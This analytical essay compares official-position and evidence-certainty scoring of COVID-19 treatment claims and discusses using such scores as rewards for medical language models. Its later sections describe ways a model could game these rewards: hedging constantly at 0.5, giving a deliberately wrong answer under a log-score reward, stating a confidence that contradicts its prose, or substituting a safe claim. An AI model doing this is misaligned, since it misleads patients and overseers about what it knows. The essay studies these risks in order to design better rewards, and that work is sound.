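A high score for always answering no mostly reflects which treatments the questions cover. A test made up of failed drugs can't be used to distinguish a careful reader from a reflexive sceptic, so a good set of questions needs a fair number of treatments that worked. The Brier score also counts every claim equally, even though refusing dexamethasone to patients on ventilators would have led to deaths and refusing hydroxychloroquine to hospital patients did them no harm.

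But always-no also shows that starting every claim at 0.5 lowered the evidence-graded answer's score on the drugs. If that answer had said 0.3 in the ten early drug cells and followed the grades afterwards, its mean on the drugs would have risen from 0.84 to 0.89, even though the lower start would have lowered its score on steroids. The figure of 0.3 comes from knowing that one of the three drugs worked, so the improvement isn't a fair result. A respondent in 2020 could instead have based a starting point on the record of earlier drugs.

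### Four claims are not 24 tests

The table has 24 cells but only three drug outcomes. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, a pharmacology review from September 2020, described RECOVERY as the only source of convincing evidence from large trials. RECOVERY settled two of the three drug claims. Checking the same claim on more dates adds no new outcome, though it shows how each scheme's scores change with new evidence.

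Steroids account for most of the gap between the two answers. On the other two drugs, the evidence-graded answer leads by only 0.82 to 0.80, and the official-position answer would lead by 0.85 to 0.82 if the emergency authorisation were coded as no position.

The overall ranking depends on how a single trial, RECOVERY, came out, and in May 2020 nobody could have ruled out a finding that dexamethasone did nothing. With that finding, the WHO and the NIH panel would presumably have kept advising against steroids and would have scored 0.99 on all six dates. The official-position answer would then lead on the three drugs by 0.87 to 0.84. The argument that confident answers on weak evidence do worse on average depends on the scoring formula and the calibration of the grades, not on RECOVERY, and these totals add little to it.

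The four claims were also famous, which biases the test in more than one way, partly because readers remember official advice that changed. On questions where official advice is right more than 85% of the time, an answer of 0.9 based on the official position scores better than an evidence-graded answer of 0.8 in the same direction. Official advice may be that reliable in a lot of ordinary medicine.

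Famous drugs also attract more trials. According to *Assessment of the Temporal Trajectory of Clinical Trials for COVID-19 Interventions*, registrations of hydroxychloroquine trials grew exponentially after one small, non-randomised report and heavy publicity, while steroid trials grew more slowly despite better evidence for steroids. Researchers therefore settled the hydroxychloroquine claim unusually fast. A less famous drug may have only weak evidence for years, and when evidence was weak, grading it scored no better than answering "nobody knows".

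The effect of hindsight is harder to measure. *Bayesian meta-analysis now* describes an early pooled analysis in which Javdani and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 591 patients and ranked hydroxychloroquine the most effective of four drugs. An examiner who read that analysis without knowing how the drug turned out might have given it some weight.

Grades published at the time offer a partial check on the test's grades. In September 2020, after RECOVERY, the living review *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* rated the evidence for dexamethasone as low to very low, while the test uses moderate. Using low certainty for steroids on all four later dates reduces the evidence-graded answer's mean on the drugs from 0.84 to 0.82, and using very low reduces it to 0.81. Both are still above 0.75, so a generous grade for RECOVERY can't explain the lead. However, hindsight may have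 shaped the grades for the spring, where most of the lead arises.

### Forecasts made at the time

Some people published probabilities in 2020, before the outcome was known. On 29 April the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a 20% chance that the best scientific consensus would find hydroxychloroquine significantly effective. In *2020 predictions*, a forecaster called Bucky gave 60% on the same question without first looking at Alexander's figure. Bucky explained that "significant" might mean only statistically significant, and that the estimate would have been closer to Alexander's if the question had meant a benefit patients would notice.

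Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader, saw Alexander's number and lowered it to 15% on 1 May. At the end of the month, in *Covid-19*, Zvi (2020) lowered his estimate to 10% because researchers were halting studies. Those halts had probably followed the Surgisphere paper, which three of its authors retracted less than a week later, so he may have moved in the right direction for a bad reason.

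The answer was no. The table applies the outcome score to these forecasts and to the test's own answers for mid-May.

| Answer on hydroxychloroquine | Probability | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi, 1 May 2020 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Alexander, 29 April 2020 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Evidence-graded, 15 May 2020 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Bucky, spring 2020 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Official-position, 15 May 2020 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.47 |

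All three forecasters scored better than the official-position answer, and two scored better than the evidence-graded one. The forecasters could assume that a much-promoted old drug would probably fail, but the evidence-graded answer could not be based on that assumption.

The forecasters were predicting a consensus, though, not the drug's effect. Alexander settled the question in *Mantic Monday* by looking up the advice on UpToDate, a reference site for doctors. A reader who thought hydroxychloroquine had about a 40% chance of preventing infection bet $10 against Zvi's $30 and lost, because the bet was also about consensus. Zvi had warned that he would win even if the drug worked, as long as the experts failed to notice. Later prevention trials leaned towards a modest benefit, so the reader may have been partly right about the drug.

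These forecasters were not reliable on everything either. Alexander scored all three on 20 questions, mostly about the pandemic and politics, using a logarithmic rule that gave zero points for answering 50% every time. Alexander and Bucky finished below zero, and Zvi finished just above it after a late change to how one question was judged. A few confident mistakes, such as expecting a quick result in the US election, cancelled out the points from many good answers.

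*Ivermectin*, a long review Alexander published in late 2021, started with 29 studies and discarded 18 for suspected fraud, poor methods or other warning signs. The remaining 11 still tended to favour the drug, but Alexander gave a probability of 85% to 90% that ivermectin does not reduce deaths much in patients without parasites.

Alexander suggested that some of the best favourable trials had positive results because they came from places where parasitic worms are common, and ivermectin kills worms. Steroids can let one of these worms multiply until it kills the patient, so ivermectin might save people with COVID-19 without affecting the virus. Alexander gave only even odds that worms had produced some of the positive results. Alexander's forecast about ivermectin, read as a probability of 0.10 to 0.15 that the drug works, scores 0.98 or 0.99, compared with end-of-2021 scores of 0.87 for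 the official-position answer and 0.75 for the evidence-graded one. The comparison is rough because Alexander's claim was about deaths and excluded patients with parasites. Early results from the large TOGETHER trial were also available by then from a recorded talk.

A larger group was similarly sceptical about vitamin D. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 89 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 10% for *Will "best practice" in treating Coronavirus involve administering Vitamin D* (2020), which resolved as no.

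The forecasts on masks are harder to use because they concern a mandate, and nobody can check what a mandate would have done. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asked 22 forecasters with strong records how various policies would affect US deaths. In early August 2020 their median forecast was that a federal mask mandate would prevent 30,000 deaths that year, out of an expected 280,000. That is a more favourable view than the test's q of 0.55 for July.

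The way Karger and colleagues paid these forecasters is a point in favour of scoring by consensus. They split the forecasters into two teams and rewarded each person for coming close to the other team's median. In a separate experiment, people rewarded for predicting their peers' forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded by the Brier score on the main measure, and slightly less accurate on a second. Both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. Matching a consensus can apparently work well when the consensus consists of probabilities from people with good records who haven't conferred.

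None of these forecasts covers steroids, the claim that affects the totals most. The closest warning about what sceptics might have said is a forecast about vaccines. In June 2020 McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, combined the forecasts of vaccine and infectious disease experts with those of trained forecasters. The group gave a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had shown 95% efficacy by then, so the forecast's outcome score is 0.23.

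## Using either scheme to train and test language models

A language model in training needs a score for every answer almost immediately, whereas a human forecaster can wait a year to see how a probability estimate turned out. On open-ended medical questions, the model's score usually begins as a doctor's opinion.

### From doctors' choices to a reward

When doctors choose between two answers, the wording of the question can determine which scheme they use. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) quotes a question from earlier research: "which answer better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community?" A doctor who takes this literally scores by consensus. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists consistency with medical consensus among the things clinicians rate.

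If researchers ask doctors only which answer is better, the doctors can consider whatever they like, including whether an answer sounds too sure. But their own doubts may be lost when their choices are turned into criteria. For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues had a language model draft 7 to 20 criteria for each pair of answers. The prompt included which answer most of the three physicians preferred, but not how the vote was split. A narrow majority therefore affected the drafting in the same way as a unanimous vote, although physicians revised the drafts afterwards.

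Keeping the vote would help only partly. It measures how much doctors disagree, and doctors who follow the same guidance can agree on an answer even when the evidence for it is weak.

ClinAlign also sorts questions by uncertainty, but its three levels only cover uncertainty about the patient: the question gives enough detail, the user could supply what is missing, or somebody would have to examine the patient. No level covers uncertainty due to weak trials. A model trained on these categories could learn to ask about a missing symptom without learning to say that nobody has properly tested a treatment.

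### What HealthBench rewards

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version in a UK government test suite, a single answer can score below zero, but a model's final average can't.

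Besides the criteria written for single conversations, several physicians validated 34 "consensus criteria" for important behaviour, such as sending an emergency to hospital. These cover 3,671 of the conversations. "Consensus" here means that doctors agreed on what a good answer should do, rather than that the answer has to match an official position, so a consensus criterion could reward admitting that evidence is weak.

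Doctors agreed less about whether particular answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that doctors split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two raters. OpenAI has another model, GPT-4.1, apply the criteria, and found that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. But Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 cases about factual accuracy and showed that the same labels could arise whether GPT-4.1 was right in 66.2% of the cases or in all of them. The labels contain only opinions, so they can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

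About a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy, which *Medmarks* describes as factual correctness and alignment with medical consensus. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, add that accuracy includes signalling uncertainty where the evidence is unclear or changing. Accuracy therefore covers both schemes, and a model's accuracy score doesn't show which one its answers satisfied.

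Another 1,071 conversations (21.4%) test how a model responds under uncertainty. In one, a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. An answer earns five points for hedging suitably and five for responding to the question and recommending professional advice. These criteria are sensible, but the uncertainty is about the patient, so an answer can pass without showing any knowledge of how good the evidence on headaches is.

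HealthBench's labels separate missing information from real medical ambiguity. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement between physicians were 2.55 times as high when information was missing, but about the same when the medical question was unsettled (odds ratio 1.01). This is mildly encouraging for certainty-graded scoring, because physicians applied criteria to unsettled questions as consistently as to settled ones. But they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, which is easier than judging how strong the evidence is.

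The two schemes can be combined. For example, a made-up rubric for the steroid question of May 2020 gives 6 points for advising against routine use and 6 for calling the evidence weak, and subtracts 6 for treating the question as settled. The maximum score is 12.

| Reply | Advises against routine use | Calls the evidence weak | Treats the question as settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steroids do not help" | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
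| "They do help, start today" | 0 | 0 | −6 | −0.5 |
| "Nobody knows, hold off" | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| "Even odds, but worth a short course in someone likely to die" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the flat "no" would score 0.5, the same as the doctor who described the evidence correctly and decided to treat. Someone has to think to add such a penalty for each question, and a rater who believes the question is settled has no reason to.

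### Drawing the criteria from guidelines

OpenAI's later benchmark is for questions that clinicians ask. *HealthBench Professional* reports that three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. Kaul and Khurshid analysed the benchmark's 1,135 criteria and traced about 86% of those on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual care, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors defer to documents when they mark answers in the abstract. Doctors may also prefer criteria that another person can check.

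A criterion taken from a guideline doesn't always score answers by consensus, since good guidelines also publish certainty grades. But some training rewards depend only on agreement with the guideline. One criterion in *Health-SCORE* (2026) requires answers to follow the latest guidelines on the condition. Mutisya (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, proposes basing rewards on carefully vetted guidelines. This would probably make marking more consistent, but it would also carry over any mistakes in the guidelines. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, scores guideline alignment and the handling of evolving evidence separately. This is useful, although it counts the handling of evolving evidence as part of communication quality rather than clinical accuracy.

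Kaul and Khurshid also show that checking answers against an official document can lead a model to treat an unapproved use of a drug as an ineffective one. They wrote a question about a patient with recurrent pancreatitis whose illness had resolved on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The options included "effective, with low certainty" and "ineffective". Google's Gemini model, told to check the answers against the drug's official label, accepted "ineffective", although the label contained no evidence on this use. When they attached the published case report, which is weak evidence because it describes only one patient, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty".

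### Rewarding a stated grade

Certainty-graded scoring could work in training much as it does in the COVID-19 test. Each training item would consist of a claim about one outcome, a date, and a certainty grade from a review published by that date. A program would score the model's probability with the same formula. Material is plentiful, since almost 60,000 grades have already been extracted from Cochrane reviews.

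A model can score well by answering 0.5 every time. With the shares of high, moderate, low and very low grades in those reviews, and the values of q used in this test, it would average about 0.96, compared with 1.00 for a model that read the evidence perfectly. In the COVID-19 test, the same answer averages 0.97 for certainty. If training also rewarded completeness or politeness, a difference of 0.04 could easily be too small to affect the model's behavior.

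Subtracting the score that "unsure" would have earned on the same claim makes the difference between hedging and answering accurately easier to see. The score becomes (0.5 − q)² − (p − q)², so constant hedging earns exactly 0 and an accurate answer earns more the further the evidence is from evenly balanced. The subtraction doesn't change the best answer to any question. Developers would still have to give the score enough weight in training and include many settled claims, because an evasive answer loses little when every claim is uncertain.

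Asking only whether the evidence is high certainty would fit the findings on how well grades predict stability, but it has the same weakness. About 7% of the Cochrane grades are high, so a model that always answered "not high" would be right about 93% of the time. Reviewers also disagree about grades, as they did with ivermectin, and their disagreements would affect the reward unless several people graded each claim independently.

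### Rewarding a stated probability

Where the right answer is known, training can use it instead of a grade. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, c, that the answer was correct. With R equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R − (c − R)²

The subtracted part is the Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0.75 with a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with a confidence of 0. Ordinary training would give 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, so it would not penalize confident guessing.

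It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and saying so. Suppose that its best answer has a chance r of being correct. The expected reward is

r − [r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c²]

which is highest when c = r, where it equals r − r(1 − r), or r². Since r² is never below 0 and rises with r, the model does best by choosing its likeliest answer and reporting the true chance. Hedging every answer at 0.5 earns r − 0.25, which is never more than r².

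This depends on the Brier score being bounded. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and its heavier penalty for confident mistakes is an advantage when marking doctors. In R, however, that penalty would sometimes give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than the best answer. With r = 0.5 and honest confidence, the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. The same would hold whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

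Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 general-knowledge questions, removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the calibration reward, while accuracy hardly changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On other kinds of questions, the error was 0.46 and 0.21.

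The calibration error of 0.03 looks better than it is, because a model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would have almost none. That model's Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model could tell its good answers from its bad ones, but not very well.

None of this work was on medicine, and it requires questions with known answers. When a treatment claim is simply true or false, the model's probability is its whole answer, so the reward would be the same as this test's outcome score. Developers could train on old claims that large trials have since settled. Kaul and Khurshid want models to learn from real treatment outcomes, including those in observational databases, but randomised results are a safer source because observational data would bring in the kind of confounding that made hydroxychloroquine look useful.

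A reward based on a confidence number can also leave the wording people read unscored. Damani's model put its confidence in a separate field after the answer. A chatbot trained this way might record 0.55 there and still write "steroids help" in the text, so raters would have to check that the two match. They would also have to check for vague wording, since "may help some patients" is consistent with almost any result. The claims to be scored have to be chosen in advance, or a model could replace a hard question with a safe statement about how steroids affect the immune system.

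### What current models do

Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models for evidence grades. Six gave no usable set of answers because they failed to follow the format or kept giving one grade. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from random choice among the four grades. But a simple statistical estimator, trained on the models' internal activity as they processed each claim, was right about 47% of the time. Its median AUROC was 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of the grades.

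That gap is easy to overinterpret, because always answering "low" would have been right on 48.5% of the test claims. The estimator also relied largely on wording, and a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences did better, with an AUROC of 78.9. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the estimator on two grading systems and tested it on another, its performance fell to about chance. The models' internal activity contained information about the grade, but there is little sign that it represented the strength of evidence in general.

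The answer key was also odd, because 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims came from single trials that the study had ranked by an automated quality score and divided into bands. The models couldn't know the cut-offs between bands, so their low accuracy is less damning. But they didn't get the order right either, since the correlation between their grades and the key was close to zero.

Models do not always fully apply new guidance, even when they have just been given it. On ChronoEvo, Zeng and colleagues' test set of 1,709 guideline revisions, even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, detected changes more often than it fully applied them, by 20.1 percentage points. Larger models in the same families generally gave better advice but did not clearly narrow this gap.

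The odds that Qwen3-4B, the small model studied in detail, kept outdated content were 4.4 times as high when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice as when it had added something new (interval 1.84 to 10.54). Prompting the model to put revised evidence first reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers but hardly affected full application. These results are a bad sign for certainty-graded scoring, because certainty is what most needs updating in a case like steroids in 2020. But ChronoEvo itself scores by consensus. It treats the newest guideline as correct, so a model with good reason to doubt a revision would lose marks.

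Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that samples eight answers from one model and looks up evidence only if they differ. On exam-style questions, all eight agreed immediately 746 times and were wrong 100 of those times (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of such unanimous answers were wrong. The eight answers come from the same training, so their agreement is even less informative than agreement between national guidelines that follow the WHO.

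Wang and colleagues then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. It changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the original may be wrong, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

### Why the COVID-19 questions can't be put to today's models

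Asking a current model the four questions, once for each of the six dates, wouldn't work as a test, because its training data includes the results of RECOVERY. Asked to answer as of 15 May 2020, it might put the chance that steroids lower deaths at 0.8. That answer scores 0.96 on outcome, far above the 0.75 for an honest "nobody knows", but the higher score would reflect memory rather than skill. Certainty-graded scoring would deduct 0.09 for the same answer, and the examiner couldn't tell whether the model had misread the evidence available in May or remembered the trial's result.

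Models are also poor at recalling past medical advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions on guidelines that had changed. Each question offers the current advice, the old advice, two wrong options and "I don't know". When the question named the year of the old guideline, models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. Their answers also switched back and forth between neighbouring years, and search tools changed the results by only −3% to 14%.

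In a replay of 2020, a language model's answers would therefore reflect the results of later trials and include mistakes about earlier advice. These errors could favour either scheme, depending on the question.

### What a fair test needs

One approach is to limit the evidence by date. One ChronoEvo condition gives the model the old recommendation but not the new evidence, and a COVID-19 version could supply only the papers and guidance public on a given day. Limiting the evidence this way does not remove what the model learned in training. Disguising dexamethasone as "drug Z" might help a little, but a model could recognise a famous study from its numbers.

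A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before the scoring date. Its developers would have to exclude web pages that were edited after that date but still carry an earlier one. They would also need raters who didn't pass hindsight on to the model through their judgements, because doctors who know that dexamethasone works may prefer answers that favour it. A model trained on less text might also be worse at interpreting trials, so a poor score wouldn't show how a stronger model would have done.

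Comparing a model's answers to pairs of claims can reveal leakage. On 31 March 2020, the evidence supported a q of 0.50 for steroids and 0.55 for hydroxychloroquine. If a model given the papers of that date answered 0.8 for steroids and 0.2 for hydroxychloroquine, it would almost certainly be using later results from its training data. Luck or real insight could explain one such pair, but not the same pattern over dozens of pairs.

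The most convincing test would ask today's models about trials that haven't reported yet. Before the results came out, examiners would fix each claim, the outcome to be measured and the smallest effect that counts, and record the official position and several independent certainty grades. The test would have to include treatments likely to work and cover many claims. If two answering methods truly differed by 0.05 in outcome score on average, and the difference varied from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.3, examiners would need about 280 independent claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

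### What developers' rules ask for

In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This is, in principle, certainty-graded scoring, which would have favoured "nobody knows" on steroids in May 2020. It could also have favoured a mistaken "probably yes" on ivermectin in June 2021 if the model had relied on the more positive review.

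OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to express uncertainty. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order. But a rater has to know which answer is right to apply this ranking, and in May 2020 the easiest substitute for knowing whether steroids helped COVID-19 patients was the WHO's advice against them.
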